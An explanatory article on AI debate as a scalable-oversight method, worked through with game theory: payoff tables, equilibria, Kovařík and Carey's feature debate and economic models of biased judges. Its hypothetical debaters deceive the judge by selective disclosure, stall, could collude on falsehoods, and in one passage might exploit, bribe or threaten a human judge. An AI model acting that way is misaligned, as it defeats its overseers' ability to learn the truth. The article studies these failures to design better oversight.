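# AI debate as a zero-sum game: equilibria, mixed strategies and the judge's error

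## How a debate becomes a game, and how its equilibrium gives the judge's error

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions a person cannot check alone. Two AI systems argue against each other before a judge who knows less than either, and the judge picks a winner. Developers would use the verdict as a training signal, so over many debates both systems would learn whatever kind of argument wins. Whether honest argument wins depends on the judge and the rules of the debate. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, gives a way to calculate this, at least for simple debates.

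### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, in *AI safety via debate* (2018), started from a limit of training by human approval. People can train a simulated robot to do a backflip by approving the good attempts, because they recognise a backflip when they see one. They may not recognise a flaw in a long answer. A second system could point the flaw out, but its criticism might have flaws of its own, and so on down. Irving and colleagues proposed to let two systems play this exchange out as a game:

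1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won, under an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing.
5. Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

In one example debate, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that both debaters thought would decide the question, not a full list of the merits of Alaska and Bali. If Alice had switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would have lost, because switching concedes that Bali is better than Alaska.

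The game is zero-sum: whatever one player gains, the other loses. (Strictly, the players' chances of winning add up to one, but subtracting a half from each makes the sum zero without changing either player's incentives.) Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both behave honestly, but rejected the idea. Nobody has an independent test of honesty, so the two could collude on statements that sound consistent but are false. Debate relies on each debater having a reason to expose the other.

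It also relies on the three researchers' central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, they hope that in every Nash equilibrium (roughly, every stable way of playing, defined below) both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Both statements are assumptions to be tested. The researchers supported them with a proof about idealised judges and a small experiment on images of digits, and said that whether the claim holds in a particular setting must be tested empirically. Human judges may keep their existing beliefs despite any refutation. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a web post that accompanied the paper, concedes that nothing guarantees optimal play or correct statements.

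### A debate as a table

The simplest debate to analyse has one debater on the right side of a question and one on the wrong side. The right debater can play argument a or b, the wrong debater can play c or d, and they choose simultaneously. Argument a completely refutes c, and b completely refutes d, but in the other two pairings the wrong debater might persuade the judge. The table gives the chance that the wrong debater wins in each pairing.

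| | Wrong debater plays c | Wrong debater plays d |
|---|---|---|
| **Right debater plays a** | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Right debater plays b** | 0.3 | 0 |

Game theorists call such a table the normal form of a game. It has a row for each option open to the first player, a column for each option open to the second, and a payoff in each cell. The wrong debater wants the payoff to be high, and the right debater wants it to be low.

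A pure strategy is a definite choice, such as always playing a. No pair of pure strategies is stable in this game. If the right debater plays a, the wrong debater plays d and wins 60% of the time. The right debater then does better by switching to b, the wrong debater responds with c, and the right debater returns to a. If the right debater has to settle on one argument, b is safer, but it guarantees only that the wrong debater wins at most 30% of the time.

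A mixed strategy is a choice at random with fixed probabilities. Let the right debater play a with probability p. Then the wrong debater wins with probability 0.3(1 − p) by playing c, and with probability 0.6p by playing d. Raising p makes c less attractive and d more so, and the worse of the two is as small as possible where they are equal:

0.3(1 − p) = 0.6p, so p = 1/3, and both sides equal 0.2.

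The same calculation applies to the wrong debater. If it plays c with probability q, it wins with probability 0.6(1 − q) against a and 0.3q against b. These are equal at q = 2/3, where both are again 0.2.

So the right debater can hold its opponent's chance of winning to 0.2, and the opponent can guarantee itself that chance. Neither can gain by changing its probabilities alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. The value of the game is 0.2, which here is also the judge's error, the chance that the wrong debater wins when both play as well as they can. Randomising cuts the error from 0.3 to 0.2 with the same judge. The right debater doesn't have to keep its probabilities secret. Its opponent may know that a comes up one time in three, as long as it can't tell which times.

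The payoffs determine how lopsided the probabilities are. In matching pennies, a textbook case, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to play heads half the time. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) also works through this game.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that, in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, the least that one player can hold the other to equals the most that the other can guarantee, as long as both may randomise. This is the minimax theorem. With pure strategies alone, the two figures can differ. In the table they are 0.3 and 0, since neither c nor d alone guarantees the wrong debater anything.

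In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), Nash extended the existence of an equilibrium to finite games with any number of players and any payoffs. He also noted that all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the players the same expected payoffs, whereas equilibria of other games can give different ones. Without this property, a debate of this kind would have no single error figure, because the error would depend on which equilibrium the debaters reached.

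### Taking turns

In the 2018 proposal, the debaters take turns, and each hears everything the other has said. The game is therefore sequential, and if nothing is hidden, neither debater needs to randomise.

When debaters take turns and see each other's statements, neither needs to randomise. This follows from backward induction, which Turocy and von Stengel describe in *Game Theory* (2003). The method finds the best choice for the player who moves last, treats that choice as settled, then goes back one move and repeats. The last speaker in a debate compares the judge's likely verdict on each possible closing statement and picks the best one. Tossing a coin between that statement and a worse one could only hurt. The previous speaker can foresee this choice and so faces the same kind of decision. Randomising protects a player whose opponent has to choose without seeing the player's move, but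 here the opponent sees it. For games of this kind that end in a win, a loss or a draw, Amir and Evstigneev proved in *On Zermelo's theorem* (2017) that if the game has finite length, either one player has a winning strategy or both have strategies that cannot lose.

We can still write a sequential game in normal form if each strategy is a complete plan that specifies a reply to everything the opponent might say. Suppose that in the example the right debater speaks first and the wrong one answers. The wrong debater then chooses among four plans instead of two arguments.

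| | Always c | Always d | c after a, d after b | d after a, c after b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **b** | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The last column is at least as high as any other in both rows, so the wrong debater cannot do better than that plan, whatever the right debater does. Such a strategy is called dominant. The right debater's best opening is then b, and the error is 0.3. If the wrong debater has to speak first, the right debater can fully answer either argument, and the error drops to 0. Choosing the order by coin toss gives an average error of 0.15, which with these payoffs is slightly lower than the 0.2 of simultaneous play.

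Converting a debate into a table can make the table very large. With ten possible openings and ten possible replies to each, the second debater already has ten billion plans, because a plan specifies a reply to every opening. But the conversion also means that a theorem about tables covers debates of many rounds. Heckett and Conitzer rely on this in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025), where they let each debater move only once.

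Irving and colleagues noted that the order of speaking might favour one side, and suggested several remedies. The debaters could play the question twice with the order reversed, or the judge could give the disadvantaged side a few points' head start, as players do in the board game Go. The debaters could also make their statements simultaneously in each round. This would treat them alike but bring back mixed strategies, and the researchers expected such a game to be noisier and perhaps harder to learn. They had a second reason for referring to Nash equilibria rather than just optimal play. A debater with limited computing power may be unable to work out what follows from the information it has, and then a game with no hidden information behaves like one with hidden information.

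### Hidden information

A Bayesian game is one in which players hold private information. Before play begins, chance assigns each player a type, which represents what only that player knows. Everyone knows the probabilities of the types, and a strategy specifies what to do for each type the player might have. In Heckett and Conitzer's version, a debater's type is its set of available actions, which are the arguments it can make.

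In the two-by-two table, keeping the right debater's available arguments private lowers the error. Let both debaters again move simultaneously, and suppose that the right debater has both arguments half the time and only b the other half. If the wrong debater can see which, it plays c against the debater who has only b and wins 0.3 of those debates. It wins 0.2 of the others, as before, so the error averages 0.25. If the wrong debater cannot see which, it cannot single out the debates in which the right debater has only b. The right debater can then play a in two-thirds of the debates in which it has both arguments. Over all debates, a is played one-third of the time, as in the original equilibrium, and the error falls back to 0.2.

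In this case, missing information hurt the debater arguing for the wrong answer. If the debater arguing for the right answer had lacked information instead, the judge's error could only have stayed the same or risen. Hidden information also gives debaters a reason to randomise when they take turns, because an opening statement may reveal what else the speaker has, much as a bet in poker may reveal a player's hand.

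### From one table to the judge's error

The judge in a real debate does not know which table the debaters are playing. Heckett and Conitzer describe this with scenarios. A scenario is a possible true state of affairs, which determines what each debater can say and which debater should win. Each scenario has its own table and its own value. When the debaters know each other's options, the judge's error is the average of these values, weighted by the probability of each scenario. If the table above comes up half the time, and in the other half the right debater has an argument that always wins, the error is 0.1. Heckett and Conitzer's general definition also weights each scenario by how much the judge loses from a wrong verdict in it.

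These figures assume that one debater is assigned the wrong answer. In the 2018 proposal neither debater has to lie, so the judge's error depends on whether a liar's chance of beating an honest opponent is above or below one half. Suppose there is one right answer and one wrong one, that a liar beats an honest opponent with probability 0.2, and that two debaters with the same answer have even chances. Against an honest opponent, a debater wins with probability 0.5 by telling the truth and 0.2 by lying. Against a liar, it wins with probability 0.8 by telling the truth and 0.5 by lying. Telling the truth is therefore the dominant strategy, so both debaters do it and the judge's error is zero, although an assigned liar would have fooled the judge in one debate out of five. If the liar's chance is above one half, lying is dominant instead, so both debaters give the wrong answer and the judge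 is wrong every time.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) gives a general model of debate with two stages. The debaters first choose their answers simultaneously, which can be written as a table of payoffs. They then argue in turns, each seeing all the earlier moves, so this stage can be solved by backward induction. The judge is part of the game's rules rather than a player. Because the two debaters have symmetric positions, the value of the answering game is zero for every question, so it cannot measure how well the judge does. The paper instead measures the judge's error by the distance between the winning answer and the truth, which can be as simple as 0 for a correct answer and 1 for an incorrect one.

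Equilibria with the same value can still produce different answers, so Kovařík and Carey count a debate as promoting truth only if every equilibrium does. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) similarly defines a debate format as successful if the answering system is right on almost all questions in every equilibrium.

### Three questions to ask of a model

The error a model predicts depends heavily on three of its builder's choices: what the judge knows, what the debaters know about each other, and who sets the rule that turns arguments into a verdict.

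Assumptions about the judge vary widely. Irving and colleagues have in mind a person with ordinary biases. Heckett and Conitzer's judge knows every possible scenario, its probability and the arguments available in it, and lacks only the knowledge of which scenario is the true one. A low error means less when the judge is that well informed. The error also depends on the debaters. In the half-and-half example above, it moves from 0.25 to 0.2 when the only change is in what one debater can see.

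The judge's rule is the easiest part to overlook because it is already fixed in a payoff table. The example treated the entries 0.6 and 0.3 as facts about how persuadable the judge is. Heckett and Conitzer instead let the judge choose the entries and announce them in advance. A judge who knew the scenario would set them all to zero. But the same pair of arguments may come up in another scenario where the other debater deserves to win, and the judge has to use the same rule in both.

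## A solved model: debaters reveal facts and the judge updates on them

A payoff table lists how often each pair of arguments fools the judge, but doesn't explain why. Kovařík and Carey derive the judge's reaction from a procedure in which the judge starts with a probability for every possible state of the world, then updates on facts the debaters reveal. For simple questions, we can then calculate what two perfect debaters would answer and the judge's error, which in this model is how far those answers are from the truth.

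### The general game

Kovařík and Carey separate the parts of a debate that are fixed from the parts its designer can choose. The fixed parts are the set of possible worlds, the prior (the probability of each world before anyone has argued), a measure of how far each answer is from the truth in each world, and the checks the judge can run. The designer can choose which answers to allow, what the debaters may say, when the debate ends, which check the judge runs, and how the debaters' payoffs depend on all this. The game starts when chance draws a world from the prior. Only the debaters see it. They choose their answers and argue, and then the judge runs one check, which reveals something about the world. The answer of the debater with the higher payoff becomes the outcome, with ties broken at random.

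If the question is which restaurant to go to, the error could be how dissatisfied the diner would be with the winning restaurant, and the check could be comparing two menus.

The judge is part of the game's rules, so even a judge who interrupts with questions would count as a chance player with a fixed strategy, like a die. An equilibrium therefore describes only the strategies of the debaters, who know exactly how the judge will react and plan accordingly.

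Kovařík and Carey call a debate ε-truth promoting in a given world if every outcome that can occur in any equilibrium lies within ε of the truth. This is a worst-case standard. They also define an average version, which weights worlds by their prior probability, and the two can give very different results for the same debate.

### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey narrow the game to get definite results, and call the narrower version feature debate. A world is an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1, called features and written W1, W2 and so on. The features could be the pixels of an image. Each question is about the value of a function f of the features, and this value also lies between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, 1 means yes, 0 means no, and the values in between are degrees of confidence.

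Each debater makes N arguments, each time revealing the true value of one feature that nobody has revealed yet. A coin toss decides who speaks first.

The debaters never lie about a feature, because the judge can check one feature per debate. If a debater misstated a value, its opponent would point out the lie, and the judge would check it and penalize the debater. This threat is enough to deter lying, so the judge never has to carry out the check. But the debaters can still give false answers and mislead the judge by choosing which true facts to reveal.

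The judge knows the prior and correctly works out what each fact implies, except that it ignores the debaters' reasons for choosing that fact. Economists call this selection neglect. If a seller says that a used car's brakes passed inspection, such a judge updates on the brakes but doesn't consider why the seller chose to mention them. After all 2N arguments, the judge's final belief b is the prior-weighted average of f over the worlds that match the revealed features.

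If the debaters answered a1 and a2, debater 1 receives

|b − a2| − |b − a1|,

and debater 2 receives the negative of that. Suppose that the judge ends at 0.7 and the answers were 0.6 and 0.2. Debater 1 missed the judge's belief by 0.1 and its opponent missed it by 0.5, so debater 1 gains 0.4. The truth doesn't appear in the formula. The judge doesn't know it, and the debaters are paid for predicting and steering the judge's belief.

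### Which answers are optimal

If the two answers differ, the debater with the higher answer wants the judge's final belief to be high, and the other wants it to be low. Backward induction then gives the final belief, which depends on who speaks second but not on the exact answers. Let *low* be the final belief when the debater pushing it down speaks second, and *high* the final belief when the debater pushing it up speaks second. Speaking second never hurts, because that debater has heard more and can still make the arguments it would have opened with. So *low* is never greater than *high*.

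Averaged over the coin toss, debater 1's payoff is

½(|low − a2| + |high − a2|) − ½(|low − a1| + |high − a1|).

Each bracket adds up the distances from one answer to the two possible final beliefs. For an answer between *low* and *high*, the sum is always *high* − *low*, since moving closer to one end means moving the same amount away from the other. For an answer outside the interval, the sum is larger by twice the distance to the nearer end. The payoff therefore reduces to

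(distance of a2 from the interval) − (distance of a1 from the interval),

where an answer inside the interval has distance zero.

Each debater controls only one of these two terms. Whatever the opponent does, a debater does best by answering somewhere in the interval from *low* to *high*, and all answers in the interval are equally good. This is Lemma 8 of Kovařík and Carey. (Their proof gives half the payoff above, because it relies on a formula that can fail for answers outside the interval. The lemma holds all the same.)

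Every answer in the interval can win in some equilibrium, so the judge's worst error in a given world is the distance from the truth to the farther end of the interval. If the truth lies outside the interval, optimal debaters never give the true answer.

The coin toss over speaking order keeps mixed strategies out of the answering stage. If the same debater always spoke second, it would win an amount equal to the gap between the two answers, provided both were in the interval. It would therefore want the answers far apart, and its opponent would want them close together. In equilibrium, the second speaker would toss a coin between *low* and *high*. The first speaker could answer with the midpoint, or randomise over answers in the interval that average to it. The second speaker would then gain half the length of the interval on average.

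### A worked case

In this example, a staircase light has a switch at each end of the stairs and is on when exactly one switch is up. This function is called exclusive or, or xor. Let W1 and W2 be the two switches, with 1 for up and 0 for down, and let f be 1 if the light is on and 0 if it is off. In the judge's prior, each switch is up with probability 0.1, independently of the other. Both are actually up, so the light is off and the true value of f is 0. Each debater has one argument, and can use it to reveal either a switch or one of many irrelevant features.

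| Switches revealed | Judge's belief that the light is on |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.18 |
| One (it is up) | 0.9 |
| Both (they are up) | 0 |

If neither switch is revealed, the judge gives the light a 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 probability of being on, which is the chance that exactly one switch is up. Once the judge knows that one switch is up, this probability rises to 0.9, because the light is off only if the other switch is up too, which has a 10% chance.

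Suppose the debater who wants a high belief speaks first. Revealing a switch would raise the belief to 0.9, but the opponent would then reveal the other switch and lower it to 0. So the first speaker reveals something irrelevant. Revealing a single switch would still raise the belief, so the opponent, who wants a low belief, can't do better than to reveal something irrelevant too, and the belief stays at 0.18.

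Now suppose that the debater who wants a low belief speaks first. If it reveals a switch, the belief jumps to 0.9, and the opponent keeps it there by revealing something irrelevant. If it reveals something irrelevant, the opponent reveals a switch, and the belief again ends at 0.9.

The optimal answers are therefore those from 0.18 to 0.9, which excludes the truth, 0. If one debater tells the truth anyway and its opponent answers 0.9, the honest debater loses 0.18 on average, which is the distance from its answer to the interval. When it speaks second, the judge's belief is 0.18 and the debater gains 0.72 − 0.18 = 0.54. When it speaks first, the belief is 0.9 and the debater loses 0.9.

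The judge's error is 0.9 in the worst equilibrium and 0.18 in the best, the same as if the judge had heard no debate. Changing only the speaking order can move the judge's final belief by 0.72.

But both switches are up in only one world in a hundred, so repeating the calculation for the other worlds gives a better picture of the whole debate.

| Switches up | Prior probability | Truth | Optimal answers | Error |
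|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Exactly one | 0.18 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.01 | 0 | 0.18 to 0.9 | 0.18 to 0.9 |

The average error is between 0.10 and 0.11, depending on which equilibrium the debaters play. A judge who heard no debate and reported the prior belief of 0.18 would be off by 0.30 on average. So the debate reduces the judge's average error, and the error is largest in a world that the judge had good reason to think unlikely.

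That defence relies on the judge's prior being right. If the judge believes each switch is up 10% of the time but the true figure is 90%, both are up in 81% of worlds, and the average error is between 0.16 and 0.75. Kovařík and Carey point out that the behaviour they demonstrate in worst-case worlds could become normal with a biased judge.

### Questions that debate handles badly

Kovařík and Carey construct three kinds of question on which feature debate fails, each meant as a simple version of a problem in real arguments.

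Some questions are unfair to one side. Suppose the question is whether all K parts of a machine work, and they do. The honest debater has to show that each part works, while the dishonest debater only has to avoid helping, so it talks about other things. If the honest debater can make only K − 1 arguments, one part is still unexamined when the debate ends.

The size of the resulting error depends on the prior, and the paper contains a slip on this point. Kovařík and Carey claim that one missing feature can produce an error of 1, the maximum, and their main text illustrates this with features that are 0 or 1 with equal probability. Under that prior, the judge believes that the last part works with probability ½, so the error is only ½. The proof in their appendix uses a different prior, in which each feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and a part works only if its feature is exactly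 1. That value has probability zero, so the judge's belief stays at 0 until the last feature is revealed, and the error is 1. If features can only be 0 or 1, the error can approach 1 when more parts are unexamined or when the judge thinks a part is unlikely to work. With three unexamined parts that each work with probability ½, the judge's belief is 1/8 and the error is 7/8. With one unexamined part that the judge thinks has a one in ten chance of working, the error is 0.9.

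Other questions leave the judge undecided, or changing sides, until the end. The staircase light example extends to any number of switches, with the light on exactly when an odd number of them are up. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, the judge's belief is exactly ½ until every switch is revealed, because the light could still be on or off. A debater who prefers ½ to the truth can keep the belief there unless its opponent has enough arguments to reveal every switch alone. If the opponent doesn't, the optimal answer is ½ and the judge's error is ½ in every world, which is no worse than before the debate.

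Skewed priors are more dangerous for this question. If the judge thinks that switches are rarely up, each switch revealed to be up reverses the verdict and leaves the judge confident that no others are up, so the judge ends up agreeing strongly with whoever argued last. With two switches that are each up with probability 0.01, one argument per debater and both switches in fact up, the interval of optimal answers runs from 0.02 to 0.99.

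Dishonest debaters can also stall. Suppose the question is whether a used car is safe, and the dishonest debater reveals that the manufacturer recalled this model for a brake fault. A garage has repaired the fault, which makes the recall irrelevant, but the honest debater has to use an argument to say so. In the mathematical version, a pair of features multiplies f by 0 if the problem is present without the fix, and by 1 otherwise. The prior makes the problem so unlikely that the judge ignores it until a debater raises it. The fix is equally unlikely under the prior, so the judge then assumes that the problem is unfixed. The honest debater could mention the repair before the recall comes up, but that also uses up an argument.

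A question can contain many such pairs, and some problems may need several facts to explain away. Suppose each debater has ten arguments and the honest one needs five to make its basic case. If the dishonest debater uses two arguments on distractions that take three replies each, the honest debater needs eleven arguments to establish the truth, one more than it has.

### Speaking order as a warning sign

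A debater who knows that its opponent can't reply may make claims that would otherwise backfire. In the staircase case, revealing a single switch is a winning move for a debater who wants the judge's belief to be high and speaks second, but a mistake if that debater speaks first. Kovařík and Carey show that if both debaters give optimal answers, the second speaker gains exactly the difference between the two answers. Randomising the order makes the debate fair to the debaters, but it doesn't make the judge more accurate.

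A designer can, however, use the advantage to detect a problem. If *low* and *high* are far apart, the truth can't be close to both. The worst-case error is at least half the gap, and it is exactly half when the truth is the midpoint, (*low* + *high*)/2. (The paper prints half the difference between the ends, evidently a slip.) In the staircase case the gap is 0.72, so even someone who has no idea whether the light is on can infer that some equilibrium has an error of at least 0.36. The actual worst error, 0.9, is larger because the truth lies outside the interval.

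Kovařík and Carey conclude that if reversing the speaking order makes a large difference to the payoffs, the debate is probably far from promoting truth. A small difference, however, does not show that the debate promotes truth. With many evenly balanced switches, the order makes no difference, yet the error is ½. The same is true of the machine with one unexamined part. A difference can also go unnoticed if both debaters happen to choose the same answer, because their payoffs are then zero in either order. A designer using this test would do better to assign the debaters different answers and run the debate in both orders.

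Kovařík and Carey note that speaking first may be an advantage with human judges, who can anchor on the first thing they hear.

### When debate gets close to the truth

Feature debate is exactly right if f depends on at most N features, because either debater can then reveal all of them alone, whichever one speaks first. In the staircase case, two arguments each would be enough. This guarantee is demanding, since for a question with a thousand relevant features it requires a thousand arguments per debater, and the judge has heard every relevant feature by the end.

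Kovařík and Carey look for conditions under which a shorter debate is enough. One is independent evidence, as in a list of pros and cons where no item changes the meaning of another. The question is how probable a hidden fact is, such as a car being reliable, given all the features.

The odds of a yes are its probability divided by the probability of a no, so a probability of 2/3 means odds of 2. By Bayes' rule, each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a fixed number, which is how many times more likely that evidence is if the answer is yes than if it is no. In logarithms, this multiplication becomes addition, so each piece of evidence adds a fixed weight, positive or negative, to the log-odds, whatever else the judge has heard.

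Each debater then presents the N weightiest arguments on its own side. Speaking order no longer matters, *low* equals *high*, and the debate has a single optimal answer. The error, measured in log-odds, is the difference between the weights of evidence that the two sides leave unpresented. Suppose the prior odds are even, three pieces of evidence for yes multiply them by 8, 2 and 2, and three pieces of evidence for no each divide them by 4. The correct odds are 32/64 = ½, a probability of 0.33 for yes.

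| Arguments per debater | Odds of a yes | Judge's belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8/4 = 2 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 16/16 = 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 32/64 = ½ | 0.33 |

A short debate favours the side with the single best argument, and here that is the wrong side.

If the debaters present their strongest arguments first, the judge can also estimate during the debate how much the belief might still change, because no later argument can be stronger than an earlier one. The judge can stop once the losing debater could no longer move the belief past the midpoint between the two answers. With an upper limit on the number of relevant features, the judge can bound the final error. For example, suppose the debate ends at a belief of 0.8, each debater's last argument changed the odds by a factor of 1.1, and at most six features remain. Those features could change the odds by at most a factor of 1.1⁶, or about 1.8, so the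 true probability lies between 0.69 and 0.88. But the rules of feature debate give the debaters no reason to start with their strongest arguments, because the final belief is the same in any order. The designer would have to enforce that order.

The other favourable case limits how much each feature can matter. Here an argument reveals only part of a feature, as when someone tells the judge which city a person lives in but not the address. Each argument gives one more binary digit of one feature, which halves the range of values that feature could still have. Kovařík and Carey assume that changing feature number i can change f by at most L/2^i, for some constant L, so the tenth feature can affect f far less than the first. They also assume that this limit shrinks in proportion to the size of the change in the feature. (Functions with a limit like this on how fast they can change are called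 Lipschitz continuous.)

Either debater can now pin down the answer alone by revealing digits of the most important features first. In n(n + 1)/2 arguments, it can reveal n digits of the first feature, n − 1 of the second and so on down to one digit of the nth. The remaining uncertainty across all features adds up to an error of at most L(n + 2)/2^(n+1). This is about 0.11L with 15 arguments per debater and about 0.006L with 55.

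Kovařík and Carey state the result more simply, as an error of at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. Their proof doesn't fully support this bound for short debates. With one argument each, for example, it gives 3L/4 rather than L/2. The proof does establish the stated bound when each debater makes at least 66 arguments. With either bound, the error shrinks quickly as the debate gets longer, even though the judge never learns all the features.

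### What the model leaves out

Feature debate's most important omission is probably the high-level claims that people use in ordinary arguments. Someone arguing that a photograph shows a dog would say that the brown patch in the middle is the dog's ear, rather than list pixels. An opponent might reply that the patch is the collar of a white cat. Kovařík and Carey describe how such an exchange could continue until one side contradicts itself or makes a claim so specific that the judge can settle it by looking at a single pixel. They regard high-level claims as critical to the success of debate.

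With such claims, some of the failures disappear. In the example of the machine whose parts all work, the honest debater could claim that they do and challenge its opponent to name one that doesn't. The judge would then check only that part. For a light controlled by a thousand switches, the debaters could each say whether an odd number of the first five hundred are up, then keep halving whichever group they disagree on until they reach a single disputed switch, after about ten steps. Kovařík and Carey's examples therefore illustrate what can go wrong, but they don't show that every form of debate will fail on these questions. A richer format may still fail when a true answer takes longer to explain than the judge is willing to listen.

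The model also idealises the judge, who knows the correct prior and calculates without error. Kovařík and Carey leave open how much worse debate works when a judge falls short of this. They suggest modelling a biased judge by replacing the true prior with a different one, as in the example of the misjudged switches. Manipulation is harder to model. A debater might discover a weakness in the human judge that no simplified model contains, or try bribery or threats. A threat could work even if the debater couldn't carry it out, as long as the judge believed it could. The designer could counter stalling and similar tactics with a second debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but that question may be harder to judge than the original.

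Lemma 8 also assumes that both debaters play perfectly. If one is much stronger, it may win while defending the wrong answer. A losing debater may complicate the debate, hoping for a lucky outcome, as losing players do in Go. Kovařík and Carey propose studying unequal debaters by giving two copies of the same program different amounts of computing time.

### How much harm selection neglect does

Some economic models suggest that a judge's naivety about selection does surprisingly little damage by itself when the people selecting the evidence have opposite aims, so it may not explain most of these errors. *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) models a civil trial in which both parties pay to produce statistical evidence and then present only part of it. The jury mistakes this evidence for a random sample and is biased by its prior beliefs, but it still reaches the decision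 that full information would support, as long as both parties choose to produce evidence.

Feature debate easily goes wrong. In the staircase case, this happens because the facts interact, so one switch means something different once the judge knows about the other. But the debaters' selection of facts can cause large errors even when every fact is independent. Suppose a hundred people answer a survey, 30 answers favour a yes and 70 a no, and each answer changes the odds by a factor of 1.1. From even prior odds, the full survey puts the probability of a yes at about 0.02. If each debater may present 30 answers, the judge hears 30 on each side and stays at 0.5. Sixty answers drawn at random would typically have brought the judge to about 0.09. The error is this large because both debaters may present the same number of answers, and the one with less evidence still has enough to reach the limit.

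*Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) models two advocates with opposite aims who each have a pool of observations and decide which to publish. An audience averages what it sees without correcting for selection. In one example, an observation is 9 with probability 1/5 and 4 with probability 4/5, so the true mean is 5. If one advocate shows only 9s and the other shows an equal number of 4s, the audience estimates the mean as 6.5.

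The remedy is to assign each observation a fixed share of attention in advance, which goes unused if the advocate withholds that observation. The advocate who wants a high average still publishes only 9s, but only a fifth of its observations are 9s, so four-fifths of its attention goes unused. The other advocate publishes only its 4s and uses four-fifths of its attention. In large pools, the audience then sees 9s and 4s in their true proportions and estimates the average at 5. If the advocates can move unused attention to their favourable observations, the estimate returns to 6.5.

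Cao and Sun also prove that, when the advocates know each other's pools, every Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed, leads to the same average. The advocate who wants a higher average publishes what lies above it, and the other publishes what lies below. Feature debate, by contrast, can have an interval of equilibrium answers. The remedy doesn't carry over directly, because debaters in feature debate share one set of facts and either can reveal any of them. Still, the comparison suggests that some of the error that might be attributed to the judge comes from limiting each side to a fixed number of arguments.

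The number of debaters can also sway a judge who ignores selection. In *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026), the judge keeps a running score for each answer, on the same logarithmic scale as the log-odds above. Each piece of evidence adds 1 to the score of the answer it supports, or 1 + λ if that answer is true. A positive λ means the truth is slightly easier to support. The debaters choose their answers in turn, each seeing the earlier choices, and then each presents one piece of evidence per round. They mainly want the judge to pick their answer, but they may also care a little whether the judge is right.

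With two debaters, two possible answers and a small positive λ, both debaters give the true answer if the debate would be long enough, even if each would slightly prefer the judge to be wrong. Both give the false answer if λ is small and negative, even if each would slightly prefer the judge to be right. The required length depends on the judge's prior. If the judge initially gives the false answer a 90% probability and λ is 0.2, the true answer takes 11 rounds to overtake it.

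With three debaters, the truth's small advantage no longer matters. An answer with two supporters gets about twice as much evidence as an answer with one, and the judge counts all of it as if it had been revealed by chance, so debaters want to be in the majority. If the first two disagree, the third decides the result, and it chooses according to its slight preference about the judge's accuracy. The first two anticipate this, so if all three slightly prefer the judge to be wrong, all three give the false answer. In the same setting, two debaters with those preferences would both have told the truth.

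People do neglect selection, at least in part. In the experiments in Enke's *What You See Is All There Is*, a substantial fraction of participants considered only the information in front of them and treated the average of a selected sample as the population average. The setting resembled news outlets that share a story depending on how well it fits what the audience already believes. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong evidence of the same mistake in an investment game where participants could learn from other people's results. The bias was worse when those other people were more sophisticated, which is worrying for debates between AI systems much more capable than the judge.

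But neither finding shows that people ignore selection completely, and Cao and Sun acknowledge that the experiments they draw on suggest people are sceptical, but not enough. A judge who partly accounts for why a debater chose an argument would form different beliefs from the same facts, and the debaters would then choose different facts to reveal.

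## Judges who ask why an argument was chosen

A judge can also learn from what a debater leaves out. If a seller praises a used car's new tyres and full service history but never mentions the brakes, a wary buyer will wonder about the brakes. Economists have built several models of judges who reason this way. These judges assume that debaters choose every argument to win, and ask what a debater would have said if the facts had been different.

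### Reading silence

Suppose a product has a quality grade from 1 to 4, each equally likely, and the seller has a certificate that proves the grade. The seller wants the buyer to think the grade is high, and can hide the certificate but not forge it. A buyer who infers nothing from a missing certificate will estimate the grade at the average, 2.5, so sellers with grades 1 and 2 will hide their certificates.

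A buyer who asks why the seller is silent can reason down from the highest grade. A seller with grade 4 would show the certificate, so a silent seller has grade 3 or lower. But then a seller with grade 3 also does better by showing it, so a silent seller has grade 2 or lower, and the same reasoning rules out grade 2. The buyer concludes that a silent seller has grade 1, and so learns the grade in every case, even though nobody argues against the seller. Economists call this unravelling.

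Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the judge is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences. In the example, the buyer has to know that the seller holds a certificate and wants a high estimate. Competition is not generally enough for a judge who lacks this knowledge or doesn't draw the inference. For example, two sellers of the same product would both hide a grade of 1.

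Competition does get the information revealed if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. If a rival who wants the buyer's estimate to be low also has a copy of the certificate, the rival will reveal grades 1 and 2 and the seller will reveal 3 and 4, even if the buyer infers nothing from silence. More generally, if the judge is about to settle on an estimate that is too high or too low, one of the two debaters would gain by revealing everything.

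This is a strong argument for making debate zero-sum, since it requires so little of the judge. But it holds only if both debaters have all the evidence and can present as much of it as they like. In the staircase example, each debater had only one argument, so neither could show the judge both switches.

### When silence proves little

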